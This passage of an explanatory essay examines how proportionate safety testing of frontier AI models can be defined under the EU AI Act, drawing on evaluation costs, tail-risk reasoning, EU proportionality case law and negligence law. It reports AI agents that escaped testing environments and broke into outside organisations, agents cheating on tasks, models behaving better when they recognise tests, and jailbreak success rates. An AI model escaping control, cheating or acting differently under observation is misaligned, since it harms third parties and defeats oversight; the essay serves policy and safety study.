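# What proportionate safety testing means when the worst harms are rare and extreme

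## Why rare and extreme harms make "proportionate testing" hard to define

Proportionate safety testing is the idea that the effort a developer puts into looking for dangers in an AI model should match the risk. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of these models to evaluate them for "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to such models.

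After a series of workshops at the European Commission's AI Office, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) reported in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* that no clear scientific method yet exists for deciding when a demand for a test is proportionate. A test costs a fairly predictable sum today and takes some weeks of work, but the harm it guards against may never happen or may kill thousands of people. There is no series of past disasters from which to estimate the odds.

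### Kinds of evaluation and what they cost

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what people can make it do. Four kinds are common, and their costs differ by several orders of magnitude.

The simplest test is a question set, a fixed list of problems with known answers. Running one is cheap. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the usage fees for running one commercial model through HELM, a broad set that Stanford researchers released in 2022, at $85 to about $11,000. Testers can often shrink such sets drastically, in one case from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. Writing good questions costs more. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, puts the cost of two leading biology sets at about $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Both kinds of spending now buy less than they did, because models outscore human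 experts on most biology sets. Testers could once use a low score to help rule out a danger, but they can't tell from a high score whether anyone could do harm with what the model knows.

In an agent task, the model gets tools and a goal and works through many steps alone. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) reports 21,730 such runs, across nine models and nine benchmarks, for about $40,000, or less than $2 a run. Harder tasks cost more. *AutoformBench* (2026), which has models write advanced mathematics in a form that a computer can check, reports spending $125,606 on 3,069 runs, or about $41 each. About 62% of that money went on failed runs, and more than half went on tasks that at most one of the nine models could solve. Testing for a dangerous ability that a model has only just acquired would probably cost a similar amount, since the tasks worth running are those at the limit of what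 the model can do. Repeating runs adds to the cost. Running each *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* task eight times instead of once would raise the total from $40,000 to roughly $320,000.

Building a test can take far more resources than running it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra then broke into it in all 12 runs, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours.

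In red-teaming, people or other AI models try to get a model to do what its developer has trained it to refuse. The security company Gray Swan has collected 8.5 million red-teaming conversations for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that red-teaming usually stops once the model produces harmful text, so it doesn't show whether a person could act on the text or whether a search engine would have been just as useful.

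Human uplift studies address that gap by comparing people who have the model with people who do not. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory study of this kind. About half of the 153 novices had AI models and the internet, and the rest had only the internet. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, they attempted tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core sequence (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It cost $1.9 million, by METR's account, and took four people more than a year. Studies on a computer need no laboratory, but they can also take months. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*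 (2026), one group of ten participants worked through written questions over two months.

These sums are all small compared with the cost of the model itself. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites estimates that put a frontier training programme in 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars, so the laboratory trial would come to less than 2% of even a $100 million programme. Time is scarcer than money. METR notes that companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and that four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running. Mougan and colleagues also count intrusiveness as a burden, for example when a tester needs access to sensitive parts of the model or interrupts its deployment. Developers often give outside testers only a limited view of the model and little time with it, according to *Expanding External Access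 To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

### Equal on average, unequal at worst

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, usually by multiplying them to get the expected loss. Suppose one activity carries a one-in-ten chance each year of an accident that kills ten people, and another carries a one-in-100,000 chance each year of a disaster that kills 100,000. Both have an expected loss of one death a year, but the disaster would kill 10,000 times as many people as the accident. The second activity carries a tail risk, meaning a small chance of a loss far larger than the usual ones.

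The two activities also differ in how much we can learn from experience. Over a century, the first will produce about ten accidents, enough to check whether one in ten was a good estimate. The second will most likely produce none. If its true probability were ten times higher than estimated, its expected loss would be ten deaths a year, but there would still be a 99% chance of a century without an accident. We would therefore discover an error in the first estimate within a decade or two, while an error in the second could go unnoticed until the disaster.

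Multiplying probability by harm also treats 100,000 deaths at once as 100,000 times as bad as one death. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) includes irreversible damage, and damage to a society beyond the total harm to its members, among the marks of a systemic risk. The multiplication leaves out both. Someone who goes by the average would spend the same on testing for either activity, but someone who gives weight to those two features would spend more on the one that could kill 100,000 people at once.

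### Two ways for a harm to be rare

A harm from an AI model can be rare because the model seldom misbehaves, or because few people would want to cause the harm it could help them cause. Tests that suit one kind of rare harm are close to useless for the other.

An AI agent that wrongly deletes a customer's records once in a million tasks would do so about ten times a day if it handled ten million tasks a day. Finding such a fault requires running a great many tasks that resemble ordinary use and counting how often something goes wrong. Gray Swan measures cheating this way, as the share of runs in which an agent cheats on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8% on this measure. A few dozen runs are enough to reveal a fault that common, but several thousand clean runs provide very little evidence about one that occurs once in a million tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6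 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a simulation of the company's own internal coding traffic, meant to forecast misbehaviour. Realism also matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would at work.

GPT-6.2 Astra, by contrast, succeeded in 12 out of 12 break-in attempts. If harm of that kind is rare, it is because few people want to attack a company's network and safeguards stop some of those who do, not because the model lacks the ability. More runs would add little, since a single success proves that the ability exists. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) make this point in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* when they write that evaluations establish lower bounds. A failure is much weaker evidence that the ability is missing. In one test they describe, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws, but when other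 researchers gave it better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them with several attempts.

So capability testers should spend more on elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability, than on sample size. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for its test, as its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that most evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case, and lists similar remedies: testing versions of a model without its trained refusals, giving it tools, or slightly modifying its internals. The risk also depends on how many people would try to cause harm, which even a perfect capability test can't measure. That number has to come from criminology or intelligence work, and it is usually a guess.

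A low failure rate for a safeguard against misuse is less reassuring when an attacker chooses the inputs. Gray Swan reports a 1.4% chance that one attempt at a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a safeguard) extracts help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra. That chance is small for a user who tries once, but an attacker who made a hundred attempts would have about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts were independent. They probably are not, but more attempts would still raise the chance of success.

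A developer can therefore spend a lot on testing and learn little. For example, a million ordinary conversations will not show whether the model could help someone build a virus, and a year of testing with virologists will not reveal the deleted records.

### A test is not a safeguard

Mitigation reduces the dangers that testing measures. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* names the main mitigations: keeping models in closed environments during research, training them to behave as intended, blocking dangerous requests and monitoring use. Testing and mitigation are easy to confuse because companies report them together. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI trained it to resist jailbreaks more firmly. On the company's set of cyber jailbreaks, which measured the effect of this training, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

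A test can prevent harm only if its result can change a decision. Suppose, hypothetically, that a new model has a one in 1,000 chance of having an ability that will lead to a $10 billion disaster unless the company buys safeguards costing $50 million. The expected loss without safeguards is $10 million, so a company that only minimises expected cost will release the model without them. With a perfect test, the company would buy the safeguards only if the test found the ability. This would reduce its expected cost to $50,000, so the test is worth up to $9.95 million. If the company would release the model without safeguards whatever the result, the same test would not improve public safety, however rigorous it was.

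Some results do change decisions. In its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic concluded from its tests that the model could help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones. The company applied the biological safeguards it already used for two earlier models and, citing the model's capabilities, temporarily widened its margin against jailbreaks.

The laboratory trial changed beliefs, but it could not have informed the release of the models it tested, which were already on the market. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasts of biological risk converged once respondents had seen the result and one another's estimates. Respondents also thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial showed a fivefold uplift, so repeating the trial could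 matter a good deal. METR's post accepts testing that finishes after release if the company keeps control of its model and can tighten the safeguards later, provided misuse in the meantime is unlikely. That argument fails for a release that cannot be reversed, such as a model whose weights anyone can download, so testing has to finish before release to affect the decision.

### Three readings of "proportionate"

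Law and company practice offer three answers to the question of how much testing is enough.

On the cost-benefit reading, a developer should run a test if it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. This reading draws on workplace safety law and negligence law. In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) used negligence law and medical-device rules to ask how much risk management is reasonable.

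On the precautionary reading, a developer should keep testing until it has resolved any serious doubt about a grave danger. This reading comes from EU risk regulation, specifically the precautionary principle, which lets authorities act against a serious risk before science has fully established it.

The capability-threshold reading of "proportionate" bases the amount of testing on how close a model is to a defined dangerous ability, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. This reading comes from AI companies' own safety frameworks and recent AI statutes.

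## How EU law judges whether a required evaluation is proportionate

In EU law, the principle of proportionality limits what public authorities may demand. If the European Commission required an AI developer to run a test that was useless or needlessly burdensome, the developer could object that the requirement was disproportionate. The principle doesn't determine how much testing a developer should do unprompted. That depends on the AI Act, where "proportionate" has a different meaning.

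### Two senses of "proportionate"

Article 55(1) of the EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to "perform model evaluation" with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing such as red-teaming (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks. Proportionality does not appear in the wording of either duty.

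The EU AI Act leaves the details to a code of practice, which must meet a proportionality requirement. Under Article 56(2)(d), as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 56 Codes of practice*, a code's measures for assessing and managing systemic risks "shall be proportionate to the risks" and must "take into consideration their severity and probability". Article 3(2) defines risk as "the combination of the probability of an occurrence of harm" and its severity. The two need not be multiplied together, so the Act does not require anyone to judge risks by their expected loss. A regulator could give extra weight to a disaster that kills 100,000 people at once and still be within the definition.

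Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society, and be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning to the companies and customers that build on the model. Hacker and colleagues find this too narrow, because less advanced models can also cause mass manipulation or discrimination. They also cite other scholars' complaint that the concept is hard to measure because it mixes technical risk, social risk and uncertainty. This second criticism matters more for proportionality, because evaluators need some measure of a risk to scale testing to it.

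In Recital (c) of the Safety and Security chapter of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025), the signatories accept that the "degree of scrutiny" should be "proportionate to the systemic risks at the relevant points" in a model's life. The only example given is the level of detail in documentation and reporting, so even this recital gives little guidance on how much testing to do. The first draft, which CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* dates to 14 November 2024, required each measure to be suitable, necessary and not excessively burdensome, but the final recital keeps only the link between scrutiny and risk.

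The general principle of proportionality limits what the Commission can ask for, while proportionality to the risk can also set a minimum amount of testing. A developer that ran only a multiple-choice quiz on a model that might help someone design a new virus would be testing far too little for the risk, but the general principle would not apply, because no authority had demanded anything. In Recital (a) of the Code, signatories also accept that they will often need state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced one can "conclusively" rule the risk out, which few simple tests could do for a very unlikely disaster.

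### The three-part test

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, gave a standard statement of the general principle of proportionality in *Fedesa and Others* (1990), a case about a 1988 directive that banned five hormones in livestock farming. Fedesa, a European federation for the animal-health industry, and several drug companies challenged the British rules that implemented the ban, and the High Court in London asked the Court of Justice whether the directive was valid.

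The Court held that a ban on an economic activity must be appropriate and necessary for a legitimate aim. If several measures would be appropriate, the authority must choose the least onerous, and its disadvantages must not be disproportionate to the aim. Lawyers now usually call these conditions suitability, necessity and balancing. The companies argued that the ban failed all three.

The ban's challengers argued that it was unsuitable because it was impossible to enforce and would create a dangerous black market. All meat contains natural hormones, which makes the banned ones hard to detect. The Court answered that inspectors had other methods of control, and that allowing only the natural hormones would not obviously prevent a black market in cheaper and more dangerous ones.

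On necessity, the companies said that information and advice would be enough to calm consumers. But the directive was also meant to protect health and remove barriers to trade between member states. The Court accepted the view of the Council, which represents national governments, that labels would not achieve those aims. A less onerous measure therefore counts as an alternative only if it would achieve the same aims.

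The companies' last argument was that the ban would cause them heavy losses. The Court weighed these losses against the ban's aims in one sentence, holding that the aims were important enough to "justify even substantial negative financial consequences for certain traders". It did not quantify the losses or the benefit to health.

The same conditions apply to a demand for an AI test. An order to run a biology quiz that every frontier model already passes would be unsuitable, because the regulator could not learn from it which models are dangerous. An order for a laboratory trial with human volunteers would be unnecessary if the regulator could learn just as much from a cheaper test. Even if no such test existed, the regulator would still have to ask whether the information was worth the trial's cost and delay.

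### How closely the courts look

The companies in *Fedesa* lost largely because the Court of Justice deferred to the legislature. Agricultural policy involves political choices, so the Court would strike down a measure only if it was "manifestly inappropriate" for its aim. The companies relied on scientific evidence that the hormones were safe, but the Court declined to examine it. National authorities disagreed about the danger, so the Court left the decision to the Council.

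An order to test an AI model would be an administrative decision, not legislation, so this reasoning does not carry over directly. But the Court of Justice also defers to administrators on complex technical questions. In *TU München* (1991), a dispute over customs duty on scientific equipment, it held that the Commission needs a "power of appraisal" when a decision depends on complex technical evaluations. *Gauweiler and Others* (2015) concerned whether the European Central Bank could buy government bonds to steady the euro. According to the Court's summary, *The OMT programme announced by the ECB in September 2012* (2015), the bank deserved "broad discretion" because it had to make technical choices and "undertake forecasts and complex assessments". Deciding how to test a frontier model involves much the same work.

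This discretion comes with procedural duties. According to the headnote in the legal database Lexploria, the Commission in *TU München* had to examine "carefully and impartially all the relevant aspects" of the case and let the person concerned make their views known. The Court declared the Commission's decision invalid because the Commission had not met such duties. A developer resisting a test would therefore probably do better to argue that the Commission had ignored a cheaper alternative or had not given proper reasons than that it had misjudged the risk. Fines are an exception to the light review, since Article 101 of the Act lets the Court cancel, reduce or increase them.

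Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has rejected such limited review. In *Weiss* (2018), the Court of Justice upheld another of the central bank's bond-buying programmes, and in 2020 the German court refused to follow the ruling. The German judges wanted the bank to weigh its monetary aims against the effects on the wider economy. Nicolaides (2020), in *An Assessment of the Judgment of the Federal Constitutional Court of Germany*, calls this "a new and impossible test" and argues that the Court of Justice understands proportionality as the least interventionist way of reaching a goal. *Fedesa* includes a balancing step, but the Court spent one sentence on it. The Court is therefore unlikely to settle a dispute between a developer and a regulator over how to weigh a remote catastrophe against the cost of a test.

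### Turning the legal test into a method

In a February 2026 article in *Science*, Mougan and colleagues tried to give regulators a more definite procedure. Nine of the 22 authors work at the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on these models, and two more work at the Commission's Joint Research Centre. The others come from universities, research groups and companies, including Irregular, in which one author declares a financial interest. All of them write in a personal capacity. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) describes the article as a significant contribution by AI Office staff that does not commit the Office. The article is therefore a good guide to how some of the enforcers think, but it has no legal force.

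These authors consider an evaluation suitable if it provides enough information about the risk it is meant to assess. They call this its informational value and judge it by four criteria. A realistic test reproduces working conditions, such as noisy inputs and incomplete information. A sensitive test registers meaningful changes in a model's performance, which a test that every model passes cannot do. A specific test measures something that matters to the risk, such as a step in an actual attack. A rigorous test meets the standards of measurement science, so its results are valid and repeatable. All four are matters of degree, and the authors set no minimum for any of them. They recommend deciding case by case, with scientific advice.

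Judging whether an evaluation is necessary requires comparing burdens. These include its intrusiveness, which covers any disruption to the developer's business or to users, and the computing power, time and staff needed to develop and run it.

Each possible test then becomes a point on a graph of burden against effectiveness. Suppose, hypothetically, that a regulator could score effectiveness from 0 to 100 and required at least 30:

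| Test | Cost | Effectiveness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5,000 | 20 | Unsuitable, because it falls below the minimum |
| B | $20,000 | 50 | Necessary for its level of effectiveness |
| C | $90,000 | 45 | Unnecessary, because B is better and cheaper |
| D | $400,000 | 80 | Necessary for its level of effectiveness |

Tests B and D lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of options that no other option beats. A test *x* is on the frontier if there is no test *y* whose effectiveness is at least as high, E(*y*) ≥ E(*x*), and whose burden is lower, B(*y*) < B(*x*). Necessity rules out C but doesn't settle the choice between B and D, because D gives the regulator more information and B is less burdensome.

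That choice is left to balancing, which rules out a test only if there is a "manifest imbalance" between its burden and its informational value. The paper says the regulator should use the latest estimate of the model's risk and account for its confidence in that estimate. If it has no estimate, it can look at early signs such as the training data or the number of likely users. It should also weigh the burden relative to the developer's size, and give less weight to constraints the developer created itself. For example, a company that left only a week for testing before a planned release would have a weak case for calling a three-week test excessive.

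They suggest doing this balancing in tiers. Testers begin with cheap methods such as multiple-choice questions. If the model clearly fails simplified tasks, it is unlikely to succeed at real ones, so testing can stop. If the result is unclear, or the model does so well that the test no longer registers differences, testers move on to longer, more realistic tasks until they have "sufficient confidence" in their estimate of the risk.

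The tiers save a lot of money if failing the cheap tests reliably shows that a model lacks the ability being tested. That depends on how well testers elicit the ability, because a first test without good tools and instructions could understate it and end the process too early.

### An example from cybersecurity

Mougan and colleagues apply the method to one scenario, in which a malicious person uses an AI model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three existing tests.

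| Test | What the model does | What testers learn | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Works on code that it knows to contain planted flaws | A failure is informative, but a success is only a weak sign of danger | Low, since the test is self-contained and runs in a simple loop |
| BountyBench | Attempts tasks from several parts of an attack, in conditions close to those of human experts | How far the model's ability reaches, and in what ways it fails | Higher, since testers must set up and coordinate several systems |
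| CyberGym | Finds and exploits flaws from start to finish, across a larger and more varied set | A realistic measure of the ability, with stronger statistics | Apparently the highest |

All the evaluations count as suitable for this scenario, although they leave out other kinds of attack, such as breaking encryption. Each also counts as necessary, because none of the others can match its effectiveness at a lower burden. The first two parts of the legal test therefore eliminate none of them, and the choice depends on balancing. The paper suggests that a regulator might require HonestCyberEval, which it describes as a screening evaluation, and ask for BountyBench or CyberGym only if there are signs of higher risk.

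The comparison is qualitative, with no numbers for the burden or effectiveness of any test. One of the authors, Vasilios Mavroudis, also helped to write HonestCyberEval. AI progress has made part of the example out of date. After GPT-6.2 Astra's success on Zero Energy, a regulator would already have signs of higher risk and would learn little from the screening test. Starting with less burdensome tests is still useful for weaker models, and for dangers where frontier models are not yet so capable.

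### Why the method falls short on tail risks

In the cyber example, testers can watch a model do what they fear, because breaking into a copy of a program is much like breaking into the real one. They can't do this for many tail risks. No test measures the probability that a model will help cause a pandemic. A biology quiz measures knowledge with good precision. A laboratory trial measures something closer to the danger, but even the largest public trial had too few successes to give a precise answer. It's hard to say which test is more effective, or how a regulator could show that two such tests are equally effective, as the necessity step requires.

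Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that no single measure of informational value is enough. They propose a set of measures covering different dimensions, with an allowance for error in each, followed by a "normative judgment" about whether the remaining differences matter. This is sensible, but it weakens the necessity step. As dimensions are added, it becomes less likely that one test will beat another on all of them, so a regulator who counts enough dimensions will find almost every test necessary for something. In the hypothetical table, test C was unnecessary because B scored higher and cost less. If C turned out to be more realistic than B, it would go back on the frontier.

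The outcome then depends almost entirely on balancing, which for rare disasters requires a probability that nobody knows. Suppose a $2 million test would lead a developer to halve the chance of a $1 trillion disaster. If that chance is one in 100,000, the test prevents an expected loss of $5 million and is worth its cost. If it is one in ten million, the expected loss prevented is $50,000, and the test costs forty times its benefit. Experts could hold either estimate in good faith, so a court that looks only for manifest error would probably accept a decision based on either. Mougan and colleagues conclude that the final choice requires a "scientifically grounded normative judgment".

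The cost-benefit, precautionary and capability-threshold readings are rival ways of making that judgment. The cost-benefit reading fits the Act's references to probability and severity, and it gives a definite answer once someone supplies the probability. But whether the $2 million test counts as proportionate then depends on which probability estimate the regulator adopts.

The precautionary reading applies when there is serious doubt about a risk and more testing could resolve it, even if the probability can't be estimated precisely. Mougan and colleagues lean this way when they write that testing until there is "adequate confidence" should carry considerable weight in the balance, and the Code recognises the precautionary principle in Recital (g). But Mougan and colleagues don't define adequate confidence, and a one-in-ten-million risk could remain in doubt after any feasible amount of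 testing.

The capability-threshold reading replaces the unknown probability with an ability that testers can measure. The tiers in the cyber example roughly follow this approach, so a model that clearly failed the screening test would need no further testing, even if someone still had doubts about it. Whoever sets the threshold must still decide how much danger is acceptable, but they can decide once, in advance, rather than separately for each model.

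EU law does not require any one of these readings. The AI Office could probably defend any of them in court if it examined the evidence carefully, considered less burdensome tests and explained its reasons. So what "proportionate" means in practice will depend a good deal on how the Office uses its powers.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce the duties on models with systemic risk since 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. The EU has postponed other parts of the Act, but not the testing duties in Article 55. For example, certain users of high-risk AI systems were due to start assessing the systems' effects on fundamental rights in August 2026, but *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) gives the date as 2 December 2027.

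The Commission used its new powers within weeks. It began by demanding information from leading developers on cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic each received a request after their AI agents hacked outside organisations over the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three other organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient.

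Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including how they had changed their risk assessments. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales. The Commission has not announced any finding against either company, and no court has ruled on how much testing the Act requires.

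The first legal dispute may be over whether the Act applies at all. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that Articles 2(8) and 3(63) exclude models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Both incidents happened during testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), an unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. That may matter here because Hugging Face has customers in the EU.

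The text partly supports each side. The exclusion is broad, and people would not ordinarily describe an escape as putting a product on the market. But Article 55(1)(b), in RGPD's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, covers risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of models. Signatories of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* have also agreed to assess risks during development, including before a model reaches the market. One way to reconcile these provisions is to read the duties as beginning with release but covering what the developer did beforehand. On that view, a developer would have no duties under Article 55 for a model that it tested but never released, however dangerous the tests were.

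The incidents also show that a test can harm outsiders, as one harmed Hugging Face. The method of Mougan and colleagues counts the burden that a test places on the developer and on users of the model, but leaves out the danger to other people. A fuller account of proportionality would include that danger, which is likely to be greatest for the realistic, long-running tests with tool access that the method reserves for the most capable models.

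## The cost-benefit reading, from negligence and workplace safety law

The cost-benefit reading comes mostly from negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Judges in Britain and the United States have long had to decide whether someone should have guarded against an unlikely accident. In one American case, the missing precaution was a test for an eye disease that affected about one patient in 25,000.

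### The case for weighing costs

A developer with ten biologists and three weeks before a release cannot run every test that might reveal something. Time the biologists spend on one danger is unavailable for others, so a rule that ignored the burden of testing would still leave the developer to choose which tests to run, but with less guidance.

People who dislike putting a price on life still have to choose how to spend a limited health budget, and medical screening shows how much the choice can matter. Jacobson and Kanna, in *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis in the Courts*, cite a review of research on yearly mammograms. Screening women under 50 cost about $105,000 for each year of life gained, while screening women between 50 and 69 cost less than $50,000. A health plan with $10.5 million to spend would gain about 100 years of life by screening the younger women, or more than 210 by screening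 the older ones.

Delaying a release can also lead to deaths. Suppose a new model would find enough flaws in hospital software to prevent five deaths a month. A test that delayed its release by two months would lead to ten deaths, and would be worth running only if it were expected to save more than ten lives. Companies and regulators may give those deaths too little weight, because nobody could identify the ten people, while the victims of a disaster would be widely known. But the harm from delay is easy to exaggerate. If hospitals can use a rival model that is nearly as good, the delay leads only to the deaths that the new model would have prevented and the rival would not.

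### The Hand formula

The best-known statement of the cost-benefit test is in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states. On 4 January 1944, two men from a tug removed a line between two rows of barges in New York harbour. Six barges broke away, and one, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in the barge. It sank with a cargo of flour. Two tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. The bargee, whose job was to look after the barge, had gone ashore 21 hours before it broke loose.

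The court had to decide whether the barge's owner should bear part of the loss. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (*P*), the gravity of the resulting injury (*L*) and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He observed that barges were constantly moving in and out of the crowded wartime harbour, that the January days were short, and that hurried men might do careless work. He weighed these risks against a bargee's need to go ashore sometimes. The court held only that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during working hours in daylight, unless the bargee had an excuse for being away. It left open whether the bargee had to be aboard at night.

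In the original Hand formula case, the precaution at issue was keeping a bargee on board. He could not have stopped the barges breaking loose, because the men from the tug would have ignored him, but he would have found the leak and called for help. His presence was a way of detecting danger, much as a safety test is. The court accordingly let the barge's owner recover in full for the damage done by the propeller but made it bear a third of the loss from the sinking. By the same logic, a developer that wrongly left out a test would be liable only for harm it could have prevented had it known the result.

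Hand also considered one added precaution, a bargee in daylight, and did not compare the whole cost of running a safe barge with all the harm it might do. The difference matters for a testing programme. Suppose, hypothetically, that a developer could run these three tests, in this order:

| Test | Cost | Further expected harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | $0.1 million | $4 million |
| Agent tasks | $1 million | $2 million |
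| Laboratory trial | $3 million | $0.5 million |

The whole programme costs $4.1 million and prevents $6.5 million of expected harm, so it satisfies the formula. But the laboratory trial costs six times the additional expected harm it prevents, and the developer would do better to spend that $3 million elsewhere. Judging tests together can also let a developer justify too little testing. A developer could bundle the question set with a $10 million study, show that the bundle costs more than the harm it prevents, and run neither.

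The result of the cost-benefit calculation depends on the order of the tests. The trial adds little here because the two cheaper tests have already caught most of the dangerous models it would find. If those tests stopped working, perhaps because every new model got full marks on them, the same trial might be well worth $3 million.

### How judges have treated small risks

English judges have reached similar results without a formula. They compare a defendant's conduct with what a reasonably competent person would have done, taking into account any special knowledge the defendant had, as *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* explains.

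In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a Manchester cricket club was not negligent when a batsman hit a ball out of the ground and it struck Bessie Stone in the road about 100 yards away. Players had hit a ball over the fence about six times in thirty years. Lord Reid considered both the chance of hitting someone and the likely injury, and thought a reasonable person could disregard a risk that small. But he declined to count the difficulty of taking precautions. If playing cricket at a ground created a substantial risk, he said, the club should not play there at all. That is stricter than the Hand formula, under which a high enough burden of precautions can excuse any risk.

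The probability of harm was also low in *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1951), but the injury was unusually serious. The council employed Mr Paris in its garage and knew that he had only one good eye. While he was hammering at a bolt, a chip of metal flew into that eye and blinded him. Employers did not usually supply goggles for such work. By three votes to two, the House of Lords held that the council should have given him a pair. A chip was no more likely to hit him than to hit a workmate with two good eyes, but it could do him far more harm.

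Cost became relevant again in *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1966), an Australian case decided by the Privy Council in London. A ship's crew let furnace oil leak into Sydney harbour. Welding on a wharf probably set it alight, and the fire damaged two other ships. The trial judge found that such oil was very hard to ignite on water, so the ship's engineer would have thought a fire possible but very unlikely. Lord Reid, who also gave this judgment, said that a reasonable person neglects a real but small risk only for a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of removing it. The engineer had no valid reason, because stopping the leak would have been easy and would have saved the oil.

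A developer that skipped a cheap test for a very grave danger could not rely on *Bolton*, because *Paris* and *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* both weigh against that defence. But these cases involved one pedestrian, one worker and two ships, and the precautions the judges required were cheap. They give much less guidance on an expensive test for an improbable disaster that could kill thousands.

A developer may be negligent for skipping a test even if nobody else in the industry runs it. The standard American authority is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their masters missed forecasts that would have sent them to shelter. Hand, again writing for the Second Circuit, held the tugs liable even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time, because "a whole calling may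 have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. A radio, like a bargee or a test, prevents harm only by alerting someone to a danger in time.

### *Helling v. Carey*: a duty to test for a rare disease

The Washington Supreme Court applied this rule about custom to a medical test in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling saw two eye doctors for nearsightedness in 1959, and they fitted her with contact lenses. From 1963 she returned repeatedly with problems that they attributed to the lenses. In October 1968, when she was 32, one of them measured her eye pressure for the first time and found glaucoma. In glaucoma, fluid drains poorly from the eye, and the resulting pressure slowly destroys the optic nerve, usually with few early symptoms. Helling had already lost nearly all her peripheral vision, and her doctor thought she had probably had the disease for at least ten years.

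Experts for both sides agreed that eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, which affected about one in 25,000 people in that age group but 2% to 3% of people over 40. The jury found for the doctors, and an appeal court upheld the verdict. The Supreme Court reversed the decision and held the doctors negligent as a matter of law, so a new jury had only to set the damages.

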